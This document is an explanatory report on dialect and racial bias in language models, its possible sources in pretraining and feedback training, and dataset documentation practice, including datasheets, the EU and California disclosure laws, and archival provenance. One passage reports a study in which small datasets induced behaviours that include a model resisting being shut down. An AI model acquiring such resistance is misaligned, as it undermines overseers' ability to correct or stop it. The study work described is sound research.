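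When Törnberg changed only names, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average. This agrees with the reversal that Gao and colleagues found in most hiring models from 2024 onwards. But 18 of the 19 still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate Hofmann's 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. They measured the gap between the dialects as the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 in favour of standard English for articulateness, but below 0.2 for determination.

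When a model was given both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank two applicants also presents them together. The opposite seems to hold for names, since the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked identical applications equally when they were given the applications side by side.

Contrary to Hofmann's findings, Kondapally and colleagues also report that labelling the dialect openly often made the bias worse. The two results are compatible because Hofmann's open prompts named a group of people, and developers have trained models to be polite about such groups. They have given much less attention to ways of writing, which is what Kondapally's prompts named. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports the same effect in German, where naming someone as a dialect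 speaker increased the bias more than giving an example of the dialect did.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) found smaller effects in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They asked ten open-weight models to judge would-be tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard English. As a baseline, they replaced the dialects with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of these preferences.

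None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. A prejudice found in all 19 models Törnberg tested is unlikely to have vanished within a year, but a developer who had read his results could have trained a model to avoid it.

### Did it come from the 1930s?

In *Covert Racism in AI*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), Hofmann's co-author Dan Jurafsky says that the models produce "terrible stereotypes from centuries ago". The stereotypes are certainly that old, but the three-part test mostly indicates that the models did not get them from old documents.

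The students' answers show that the norm existed in 1933, and the models reproduce something like it. But nobody has removed 1930s text from a model's training data and repeated the test, so it isn't known whether that text causes the resemblance. Newer text could also produce it. Of the four surveys, the one from 1933 had the most negative answers, and the models' adjectives were even more negative, so any uniformly hostile source would match 1933 best. Web forum posts from 2015 that called Black people lazy, ignorant and stupid would agree closely with the 1933 answers and hardly at all with the 2012 ones, even if their writers had never read anything from before they were born.

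The students surveyed in 2012 may also have withheld some opinions. Hofmann and colleagues note that researchers disagree about what the improvement in the surveys means. If some people stopped admitting to a stereotype without giving it up, they could still have been writing it anonymously online.

The training data supports the same conclusion. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues list the training data of well-known models. Web pages made up all of GPT-2's data, 99% of T5's and 90% of RoBERTa's, and these three models' adjectives overlapped most clearly with the students'. Some web pages reproduce old books and newspapers, but most are recent. Hofmann and colleagues themselves blame web text, and give the example of "mock ebonics", in which people parody the dialect for laughs.

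People most likely passed the stereotype on to each other for eighty years and then wrote it down again on the web. Because those records are new, a developer who deleted every 1930s document from the training data would probably change the model very little.

Another possible cause, unrelated to race, is that models respond negatively to writing that is hard for them to predict. Abdullah and Orji tested this with two Nigerian varieties of English. Nigerian Pidgin, which was much harder for the models to predict than standard American English, attracted negative adjectives. Nigerian Standard English was easier to predict than standard American English and attracted fewer negative adjectives. Across the four varieties, the correlation between difficulty and negativity was 0.92, but with only four points, a correlation this strong turns up by chance about 8% of the time.

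Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the effect and learned stereotypes the rest. Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate, which fits unfamiliarity because it is not a coherent stereotype of anyone. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain why Pidgin speakers were especially likely to be described as "corrupt" tenants and "foreign" neighbours, while speakers of African American English were described as "shady". Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could account for their results.

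An experiment could separate these causes. A researcher would train several small models on a web corpus, several on the same corpus without its digitised old text, and several on the corpus without recent pages that mock the dialect, replacing whatever was removed with neutral text. Running Hofmann's test on all the models would then show which deletion, if either, changed the results.

### How far down post-training reaches

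Hofmann compared two finished products. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) used a better design, testing each model before and after they trained it on feedback themselves. They applied three common training methods to Llama 3 8B and one of them to Mistral 7B, mostly using a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

The hidden associations barely changed relative to one another. In one run, traits moved towards African American English by an average of 0.175 on the logarithmic scale, but nearly all of them moved by about the same amount. Training on 74,806 examples translated into the dialect also made little difference, though open associations were easier to shift.

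The pattern in Llama 3 only partly matched that of 1933, though. The model linked the dialect with both very flattering and very unflattering traits, and standard English with neutral ones. Meta's own post-trained version came closer to treating the dialects alike, but it linked nearly all traits, good and bad, more with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, using preference data that was not about dialect. Their results suggest that ordinary feedback training doesn't remove this prejudice, but they don't rule out that other training could.

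Kondapally and colleagues tried to reduce the prejudice directly by training Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half the traits and grew for others, though the paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. When the model compared tweets side by side, the gap grew for eight of the twelve traits. Letting a model reason before it answers may help, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so reduced bias in some cases.

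Post-training can also add prejudice. Developers often train a reward model, which learns from human ratings and then scores a chatbot's answers in the raters' place. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that such models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English, and often scored text in the dialect below the equivalent in standard English. A chatbot trained to score well on them could learn to avoid the dialect even if its pretraining text had been fair, in which case the prejudice would have come from raters in the 2020s.

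### Old pretraining, new tuning

Longpre and colleagues tested more directly whether later training makes up for old text. They trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of the web corpus C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then tuned each model on examples from particular years, for tasks such as summarising news, and tested it on examples from every year.

Models with older pretraining text still tended to do worse on newer tests, even after tuning on plenty of examples from the test year. Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year of mismatch between pretraining and test, and by 2.84 points, about seven times as much, for each year of mismatch between tuning and test. Later training therefore did more to bring a model up to date, but it could not remove a small effect of the older pretraining text. That effect was larger in these models than in much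 smaller ones with 20 million parameters, so it might be larger still in today's chatbots, though that is too far to extrapolate safely.

These tests measured performance, not values. A model can lose points on 2022 news because its training data doesn't mention a new politician, but that doesn't show whether it still reproduces old views of women. The oldest and newest texts were also only nine years apart.

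Another of their experiments is more relevant to values. Removing books, which make up 7% of the text in the Pile, reduced the models' tendency to produce toxic text by about 6% and made them worse at answering questions. This meets the third part of the test, though the researchers did not sort the books by age.

### Asking a model what it thinks

Giving a chatbot a questionnaire would be much simpler. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard psychological tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour. Each model wrote reference letters for men and women to test for sexism, and recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a city to test for racism.

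The questionnaire scores did not predict the models' behaviour, and for sexism and racism, models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but emphasised warmth and generosity in its letters for women. Larger models tended to have lower racism scores than smaller ones from the same family but show more bias in their recommendations. Hofmann found the same split between open and hidden prejudice. Some models also answered the questionnaire inconsistently. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to only 28% of the questions about racism.

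Jung and colleagues suspect that a blunt question about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, but a request for a letter doesn't. They tested only one kind of behaviour for each prejudice, and a count of warm words is a crude measure of sexism. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust claims about a model's values that are based only on a questionnaire.

Other tests also have limits. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) varies the place and year stated in a prompt to see whether stereotypes reappear, but does not claim to measure what a model believes. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), researchers told ten models that common stereotypes are true, then tested the models in English. Every model's stereotype score rose, but only by 0.013 on average. The scores may reflect something stable in the models, or the test may not be sensitive enough to detect much change.

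Hofmann's method avoids blunt questions, but choosing an adjective is not the same as making a decision. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) compared several kinds of judgement, using 15 pairs of sentences and three models. Dialect strongly affected the adjectives, jobs and backgrounds that the models assigned to speakers. But when asked whether the speaker was likely to get into trouble, the models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both dialects. A hidden association may therefore affect one kind of decision, such as hiring, but not another, so each kind has to be tested directly.

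### Value lock

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned of a more general problem, which they called value lock, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Social movements change how people talk about a subject, but a model's training text stops at some date. If institutions come to rely on the model, it can keep older, less inclusive views in circulation. In one of their examples, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about police shootings of Black people as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, and improved articles on earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned from the thinner coverage. Bender and colleagues thought that retraining large models often enough to keep up would cost too much. They accepted that further tuning could help if someone chose the new data carefully and checked the result.

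Developers now retrain often. OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, all included in Törnberg's study, within about fifteen months. Developers can also correct a particular bias quickly, as they apparently did with the hiring penalty for Black names. This evidence suggests that the cost of retraining no longer forces large companies to keep old biases in their models.

Dialect prejudice persisted even though developers replaced their models several times between Hofmann's study and Törnberg's. Törnberg suggests that companies corrected what auditors could easily see. It is easy to swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" on a résumé, but few people think of rewriting the cover letter in another dialect. Retraining on newer text also helps only if that text is better, and Longpre and colleagues found that web text collected in later years was only slightly less toxic.

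People also keep using old models after their developers have moved on to newer ones. Longpre and colleagues estimated that versions of four models from before 2020 made up about 58% of all downloads from Hugging Face in April 2023. The four were BERT and the three models whose stereotypes had matched those of the 1933 students: GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

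## Datasheets and disclosure laws

BERT and RoBERTa, older models that people were still downloading in 2023, were trained partly on BookCorpus, a collection of self-published ebooks. Its creators introduced it with one paragraph and six statistics, which told users almost nothing about the attitudes in the books. Researchers have since tried to get developers to document their datasets, and lawmakers in Europe and California now require some documentation. For tracing inherited norms, the most important details to disclose are how old the records are and who made them.

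### What a datasheet asks

A datasheet is a structured document that states why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains and how people should use it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, and to write the answers by hand, because the work is meant to make them think. These are the questions most likely to expose an inherited norm:

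| Question, in short | What an honest answer could expose |
|---|---|
| Does the collection period match the period when people created the data? | Books from the 1880s in a corpus from the 2020s |
| Did someone observe each value directly, or derive it from other data? | A kidney result that includes a multiplier for race |
| Does each example have a label? | Past admissions decisions that serve as right answers |
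| Does the dataset identify groups of people, and how? | Ethnic origin guessed from a surname |
| Is it a sample, and does it represent the whole? | A newspaper's obituaries that leave out servants |
| Did anyone save the raw data? | Whether a later user can undo an adjustment |
| Could its composition or collection lead to unfair treatment? | Medical spending that stands in for illness |

The datasheet question most relevant to old records is whether the data was collected in the same period it was created. "Datasheets for Datasets," by Gebru and colleagues, gives a recent crawl of old news articles as an example of a mismatch. If the periods differ, the dataset's creator has to describe when the material was written.

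Most of the other questions are about whoever assembled the dataset. A hospital's data team could explain why it built a dataset and who paid for it without mentioning the laboratory that adjusted the results. The team might not even know about the adjustment. Archivists use "provenance" mainly for the person or organisation whose activity produced a record, but Gebru and colleagues say datasheets are not intended for tracking provenance.

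Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. They found that the teams were likely to avoid legal and ethical questions in a separate section, so they spread those questions through the other sections.

### A late datasheet for BookCorpus

*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) provides the datasheet that BookCorpus lacked. By then, BookCorpus's creators had replaced the download with a one-line instruction to collect their own copy from Smashwords, the ebook site where the creators had found the books. A deprecation notice would have given users far more information. Bandy and Vincent got the files through a security hole in the creators' website, which they reported. They compared the files with a newer imitation of BookCorpus and with the catalogue entries of 411,826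 books on Smashwords.

The creators of BookCorpus described it as 11,038 books, but it contained only 7,185 different ones, some of which appeared up to five times. They also set a minimum of 20,000 words per book, yet 655 files were shorter and 98 were empty. A notice asking readers who had not bought the book to buy a copy appeared 788 times. Romance novels made up 26.1% of the collection, compared with 16.0% of the books on Smashwords.

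Of everything in the datasheet, the romance figure comes closest to revealing a norm. Bandy and Vincent mention one novel, about a policeman and a girl from a coffee shop, that Smashwords lists under "alpha male" and "submissive female". They suggest that such books could add to gender bias in language models. This is plausible, and later researchers could use the datasheet to investigate it, but Bandy and Vincent did not count how many of the romances had similar tags or test a model.

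They also added questions to the standard list, including who wrote the books and why. Their estimate of 3,490 authors is too high because they typed 7,815 books instead of 7,185. With the right number, the same method gives about 3,200.

Bandy and Vincent's datasheet lists as "unknown" which of the creators collected the books, when they did it, and whether they kept the original files. The separate book files contained over 170 million fewer words than the version split into sentences, and Bandy and Vincent could not fully explain the difference. They also could not confirm that Google had trained BERT on the same version. An auditor can count duplicates at any time, but only the people who made a dataset know how they made it, and they could have written these facts down in a few minutes.

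### Missing licences and empty fields

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, checked documentation on a much larger scale. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use in post-training. They looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the licences listed on three websites.

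GitHub, a site for sharing code, listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers With Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After the team searched the papers and repositories by hand, 30% of the datasets still had no licence. Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites' licence information was too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers With Code. By their own counts, these figures include many datasets that had a restrictive licence but for which the site listed none. Without those datasets, the shares fall to 9%, 16% and 2%. Contributors had often confused the licence for a project's code with the licence for its data.

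A licence doesn't record a text's values, but companies have a strong legal reason to keep track of licences, so if these are missing, records of less urgent facts are probably worse. Even this audit could date most text only by its dataset's publication date, which is the latest the text could have been written. A dataset published in 2023 could consist entirely of letters from 1850. Mahari and colleagues add that the original sources often get lost as people repackage datasets into larger collections.

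Their remedy is an automatically generated summary, the opposite of what Gebru and colleagues wanted. A developer who combines hundreds of datasets can't realistically read or write a datasheet for each one, so automation is probably unavoidable at that scale, though software can only collect answers that somebody has already written down.

Audits of those answers give very different impressions. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards, the short datasheets on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. This is encouraging, since popular datasets matter most, but a filled-in section can still omit the important facts. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that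 only 18% of 321 cards documented the source of the data.

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first presented at a conference in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked whether the pages for 100 popular datasets on four sites included particular facts. For 95 of the datasets, the page described what people had already used the data for. Only 19 gave the collection period, and two described uses to avoid. The creators had mostly written to promote their datasets, and nobody required them to write anything else.

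Outsiders can sometimes fill gaps in a corpus's documentation by examining the corpus themselves. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, built software that searches and counts the contents of very large corpora, including the dates of texts. They applied it to ten corpora and found that about half the documents in one, RedPajama, were duplicates. Outsiders can do this only if the developer shares the corpus, and the developers of the leading chatbots don't share theirs.

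### What the two laws ask

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022. *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, a copy of the law's current wording in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists twelve things a developer's summary must cover.

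| Does it ask … | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| when people wrote the material? | No | No |
| when the developer or compiler collected it? | Yes for scraped data, only sometimes for ready-made datasets | Yes |
| which institution made the records? | No, but it asks for the names of large public datasets and the biggest web domains | No, but it asks for the "sources or owners" of the datasets |
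| how much text came from each source? | No, only for one of three broad size ranges overall | No, only for the number of data points, which can be a range |

If a developer scraped a 1955 court opinion from a legal website in March 2025, both laws require the developer to disclose the 2025 collection date but not the opinion's 1955 date. The European summary lists the website only if it is among the top 10% of the developer's scraped domains by amount of content, and the developer need not name the court.

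Developers may also not have to name the library books they train on. The EU template requires a developer to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets of that kind used in training. Harvard's books contain 242 billion tokens, so a developer that used them all would have to name them only if its public text datasets totaled less than about 8.1 trillion tokens. Above that total, the developer need only describe its smaller datasets in general terms. A developer that names a dataset usually provides a link and need not give any dates.

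The template has a box for other relevant characteristics of the data, such as regional or demographic ones, "where such information is readily available". A developer could state the age of its text there, but doesn't have to. The Commission says the summaries may also help companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination, but most of the detailed questions help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work.

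California's AB 2013 comes slightly closer on two points. It requires developers to disclose each dataset's source or owner, which may be the institution that made the records, as when a hospital sells its own files, but is more often whoever compiled them. Developers must also state whether the datasets are entirely in the public domain. A yes would suggest that the text is old, but a large developer will nearly always have some copyrighted material and answer no.

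### Who has complied

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for the training-content summaries that EU law requires. They found summaries from four smaller developers but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The requirement had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

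The closest match from a major developer was a "Data Summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which resembles the template but does not mention the AI Act. In response to a question about using public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues gave the document a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft was not yet required to publish a summary, though, because Phi-4 came out before August 2025.

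Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades, an A and an A+. Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document on up to 242 points, mostly for how well the developer filled in the template. A developer could get full marks without saying how old any of its training text was.

The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, though the questions were about safety incidents. The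 AI Office may check whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but it will not check individual works against the training data.

AB 2013 is weaker as written. Conventus Law, a legal news site, points out that the law does not define the "high-level" summary it requires and has no enforcement mechanism. xAI still sued California over it in December 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

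### Objections to disclosure

Trade secrecy is the strongest objection to disclosure, because the choice and mixture of data partly determine how good a model is. AB 2013 has no provisions to protect trade secrets. The Commission tried to address the objection by asking for less detail about licensed data and not asking for the exact mixture. This compromise is reasonable for copyright, since a novelist mainly wants to know whether a developer used her book. It works less well for inherited norms, because the effect of old text on a model probably depends on how much of it is in the training data.

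Disclosure can also invite lawsuits. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet may expose its authors to legal risk, and Mahari and colleagues think copyright disputes have made developers less willing to name their sources. This is a poor reason for secrecy from the public's point of view, because the Commission wants the summaries partly so that people can enforce their rights. Jacqui Irwin, the California legislator who sponsored AB 2013, wants consumers to be able to "better evaluate if they have confidence" in a system, according to *AB 2013* by the law firm Perkins Coie.

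Gebru and colleagues admit that writing a datasheet always takes time, but they expect it to save some of the time that creators spend answering users' questions one by one. The example of BookCorpus suggests that a datasheet takes the least time to write at the start, while the people who know the answers are still working on the dataset.

Asking developers how old their text is would raise few of these difficulties. If a developer reported that 2% of its text dated from before 1930, competitors would learn very little. Accuracy would be a bigger problem, since nearly a third of the volumes on Harvard's list have no usable date and many web pages reproduce older writing. But a developer could report the undated share separately, and even a rough figure would be better than outsiders' current guesses.

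### Reading the data itself

Even with complete disclosure, a reader might not be able to predict what a model will learn. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to read small datasets and predict how each would change a model trained on it. The researchers chose from eight behaviours, including acting as if living in the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues collected 168 guesses from 21 researchers, after excluding four other people who failed an attention check.

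In 63% of cases, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset induced. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets induced several of the eight behaviours. A leading AI model scored 86% on the same datasets. When only the behaviour each dataset was meant to induce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the AI model 57%, while random guessing would have scored 12.5%.

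The model's 86% overstates its skill. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist being shut down, which was true of 67% of the datasets. Someone who always gave that answer, without reading the datasets, would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. The stricter score is therefore a better guide, and the AI model still did far better than the people by that measure.

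The study probably makes inspection look somewhat worse than it is. Ye and colleagues wanted datasets with unexpected effects, and the researchers who inspected them typically spent only 2.6 minutes on each. A historian with a week and a box of hospital files might do much better. In other ways, the researchers' task was easier than auditing a real corpus, which has billions of pages and no list of possible answers. They had only 150 examples to read and eight answers to choose from.

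## Archival practice, and racial covenants in California deeds

A historian who opens a box of old hospital files usually has help from an archivist, who has recorded where the box came from and what the hospital threw away. Developers can provide some of the same information in datasheets, but archivists have had about two centuries to work out what else a reader needs. Since 2020, several researchers have proposed that people who build training data should borrow archivists' methods. The amount of text makes this difficult, and a project in California has tested one way to deal with it.

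### A police department's files

Suppose a police department gives the city archive its files from 1920 to 1970. The archivist keeps them together and separate from the hospital's and the courts' files, even when all three have papers about the same man, because the meaning of a word depends on who wrote it. For example, "vagrant" is an accusation in a police file, but in a charity's file it may be a reason to give someone a bed.

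She also keeps the files in their original order. In one drawer, detectives put photographs of strike leaders among those of burglars. Moving the strike leaders' photographs to a new "labour history" folder would help anyone researching strikes, but it would destroy the evidence that the police treated strikers as criminals, since no single photograph shows this.

The archive has room for only a few hundred boxes, so the archivist has to decide which records to keep and which to destroy. This reasoned decision is called appraisal. She keeps every murder file and one in fifty of the files on minor arrests, and destroys the parking tickets. She also writes down what she did and why, so that nobody who finds few arrests for drunkenness in the archive concludes that they were rare in the city.

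Then she turns to the catalogue, where a predecessor listed one set of files in 1955 as "Sexual deviants". She changes this to "Arrests of men under laws against homosexuality, 1931–1962" and keeps the old title in a dated note, because older books cite it and it is evidence of how archivists thought in 1955. She doesn't change what the police wrote on the folders.

Some events left no record in the archives. A sergeant may have refused to write down complaints about his officers, and people who feared the police didn't call them. Archivists call such gaps silences. Some are deliberate. Jo and Gebru (2020) note in *Lessons from Archives* that Gestapo officers burned their records at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. The South African archivist Verne Harris, writing about the apartheid government's files, concluded that researchers see only "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver"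 of what happened.

A developer who adds the police files to a training corpus usually undoes most of the archivist's work. The developer mixes documents from thousands of sources in random order, and filters delete some without recording which. A model trained on the result can learn which surnames tend to appear near "vagrant", but the corpus gives it little evidence that only the police used the word that way.

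### What machine learning could borrow

Jo and Gebru want data collection to become a specialism within machine learning, with its own careers and institutions. They describe a scale from "laissez-faire" collection, in which researchers take whatever is available, to "interventionist" collection, in which they decide what they need and look for it. As evidence that language researchers mostly take what is available, they went through the titles of papers at a 2019 conference. At least seven papers were about Twitter, five more were about social media, and nine used online news.

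Archivists start with their archive's mission statement, which commits them to a subject or a group of people, and then look for records. Harvard's Schlesinger Library, for example, has a mission to document women's lives. A developer with a similar commitment to servants of the 1920s would look for their letters, but would probably find far too few to train a model.

Jo and Gebru's other suggestions are more procedural. Dataset creators would record everything they added or rejected, and several people would check each decision. Contributors could mark material as sensitive and limit who sees it. Small institutions would share costs, and a professional body would enforce a code of ethics. Jo and Gebru think these lessons apply best to text and images, and they warn that human selection doesn't guarantee balance. Newspaper editors' choices, for example, can reflect their political views and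 the need to keep readers.

In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) go a step further and treat existing training corpora as informal archives. On this view, filtering is appraisal, whether or not the person who writes the filter thinks of it that way. They compare four well-known corpora:

| Corpus | How its creators chose good text | What they did about offensive text |
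|---|---|---|
| WebText (OpenAI) | Took web pages linked from Reddit with a score of at least 3 from users' votes | Removed it using a block list |
| The Pile | Filtered the web pages but not the other sources | Mostly documented it and left it in |
| ROOTS | Wrote rules against repetition and stray page code | Removed documents with a high share of flagged words |
| Dolma | Wrote rules, some based on earlier corpora | Used different classifiers and rules for each source |

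Reddit's users therefore did much of the appraisal for WebText without knowing it. Other developers filter for text that resembles Wikipedia. Desai and colleagues cite research showing that such filters tend to reject writing by people from poorer, less educated and rural areas. Desai and colleagues accept that someone has to select, and that at this scale software has to do much of the selecting. They object that most dataset creators explain so little about how and why they chose.

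They also think a corpus matters apart from any model. Web pages change and disappear, so a training corpus may hold the only copy of a deleted page. Developers also copy one another's filters, so one team's judgement about good writing can spread to other teams' corpora.

The comparison is useful because it presents a filter as a decision somebody made and could have made differently. It works less well for explaining why material is kept, because an archivist keeps records for readers she cannot foresee, while a developer mostly keeps what improves a model's scores. Both papers are arguments, not experiments, so they leave open whether a model trained on carefully appraised text would behave any better.

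### What archivists mean by provenance

Some archivists object that this borrowing misses the idea their profession is based on. AI researchers usually use "provenance" to mean tracing a dataset to its source, confirming that nobody has tampered with it, and finding out who holds the rights. The Data Provenance Initiative's audit of missing licences is an example. The critics think it concentrates on licences because lawsuits are the most immediate threat.

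Archivists use "provenance" to mean the people and activities behind a body of records, and in recent decades many have widened it to include the society those people lived in. The archival scholar Tom Nesmith gives the example of a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck wrote on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Its provenance includes Steinbruck and his employer, but also the Aboriginal communities who already wrote on birchbark, his marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that preserved the journal, and the editors who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

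In the police example, a licence audit would establish that the arrest register is a public record and free to use, but not that the people in it neither wrote it nor agreed to be in it. The archival scholars Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor argue that archivists have duties to the people who made the records, the people described in them, readers and the wider community. Of these groups, copyright protects only the makers, and often it does not protect them either.

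The critics also doubt that a standard form can replace an archivist. They think someone with training has to interpret the records, and would like AI developers to employ "data archivists" to do this. Caswell is more pessimistic, and argues that turning an archive into data can remove its context and meaning.

The archivists are right that a licence reveals little about anybody's norms, but the Data Provenance Initiative was mostly trying to solve a legal problem, and lawyers need to know who owns what. The broader idea of provenance is also hard to apply at scale. If Steinbruck's marriage counts as provenance, it isn't clear where a cataloguer should stop, and a web corpus has millions of authors. A developer might be able to keep only the maker, date and original purpose with each document. Even that would be more than most corpora offer, and it would let a researcher remove one institution's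 records and retrain a model to see what changed.

### Scoring datasets by an archivist's standards

*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) measures how well machine-learning researchers meet standards from data curation, a field that grew out of archives and libraries. The University of Toronto team scored 60 datasets presented at the conference from 2021 to 2023. They used 18 criteria, each with a minimum standard and a higher one, from their earlier paper *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024).

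The team refined the scheme on 30 of the datasets and took its main results from the other 30. Two reviewers scored each of these and discussed their disagreements. The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%. The median scores fell over time:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards met | 78% | 67% | 61% |
| Higher standards fully met | 29% | 25% | 13% |

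This is disappointing because the conference asked for more documentation each year. But there were only about ten datasets per year, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no sign of improvement.

All 30 datasets passed on explaining their purpose, but none passed on "context awareness", the criterion closest to institutional values. It requires creators to discuss how their own backgrounds and beliefs may have shaped the data. None passed partly because datasets were marked strictly, failing automatically if their creators had not written a dedicated statement on this. Like most of a datasheet, such a statement would describe the dataset's creators rather than the people who made the original records.

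Other scientists may document their data less thoroughly. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 dataset papers from the same conference and years with papers in journals that publish scientific data. Social concerns came up in 58% of the conference papers and 12% of the journal papers. Among papers on language datasets, 72% of those from the conference and 17% of those from the journals described the circumstances in which people had spoken or written.

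Dataset creators complain of a lack of guidance and money. In 2022, Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 of them, including people behind C4 and LAION-5B, for *Building Better Datasets* (2024). One said that "there's no real guidelines" for handling their common problems. Another had filmed people assembling IKEA furniture, mostly students from his computer science department, and only a quarter of those filmed were women. His team knew this was a flaw but couldn't afford to recruit more. When they ran a standard program for detecting body positions on the videos, it did worse on the women.

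Scoring a dataset took the Toronto reviewers about an hour. NeurIPS accepted 322 papers for its datasets track in 2023, so assigning two reviewers to each would take about 640 hours in total, which a large conference could manage. Software might reduce this time. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) scored 100 papers by hand and used language models to score papers from a range of conferences. But an hour is enough only because the reviewers assess the documentation, and reading the data itself would take much longer.

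### Founders' values and trillions of words

One objection to taking archives as a model is that archivists have norms of their own. Jo and Gebru concede that until the 1960s archivists mostly preserved the papers of governments and social elites. A developer who copied their selections would inherit those norms.

Many archivists now agree and no longer claim to be neutral. Their best reply is that a recorded choice can be corrected later. In the police example, a researcher who knows that the archivist kept one in fifty files on minor arrests can count each surviving file fifty times. She can't correct for a web filter that left no log. She also can't correct for silences, because nobody knows how many complaints the sergeant refused to write down.

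The other objection is that there is too much text for people to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 67 million hours to read a trillion words, which is a year's work for some 33,000 people. But archivists don't read every page. They often appraise a whole set of files at once, based on what the office that created them did. Developers could do the same for the 22 sources in the Pile, but it would be impractical for each of the millions of websites in a large crawl. They could also use software to search for a particular norm and have people decide what to do with the results, as Santa Clara County did with its property deeds.

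### 84 million pages of deeds

A racial covenant is a clause in a property deed that bars people of certain races from buying or living in a home. One Santa Clara deed from 1940 allows only members of "the Caucasian Race", with an exception for servants. Such clauses bound later owners as well as the first buyer. The US Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but they remained in the deeds. Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford University's RegLab, had to sign papers containing one, according to Stanford Law School's *Using AI to Map Racial Covenants*.

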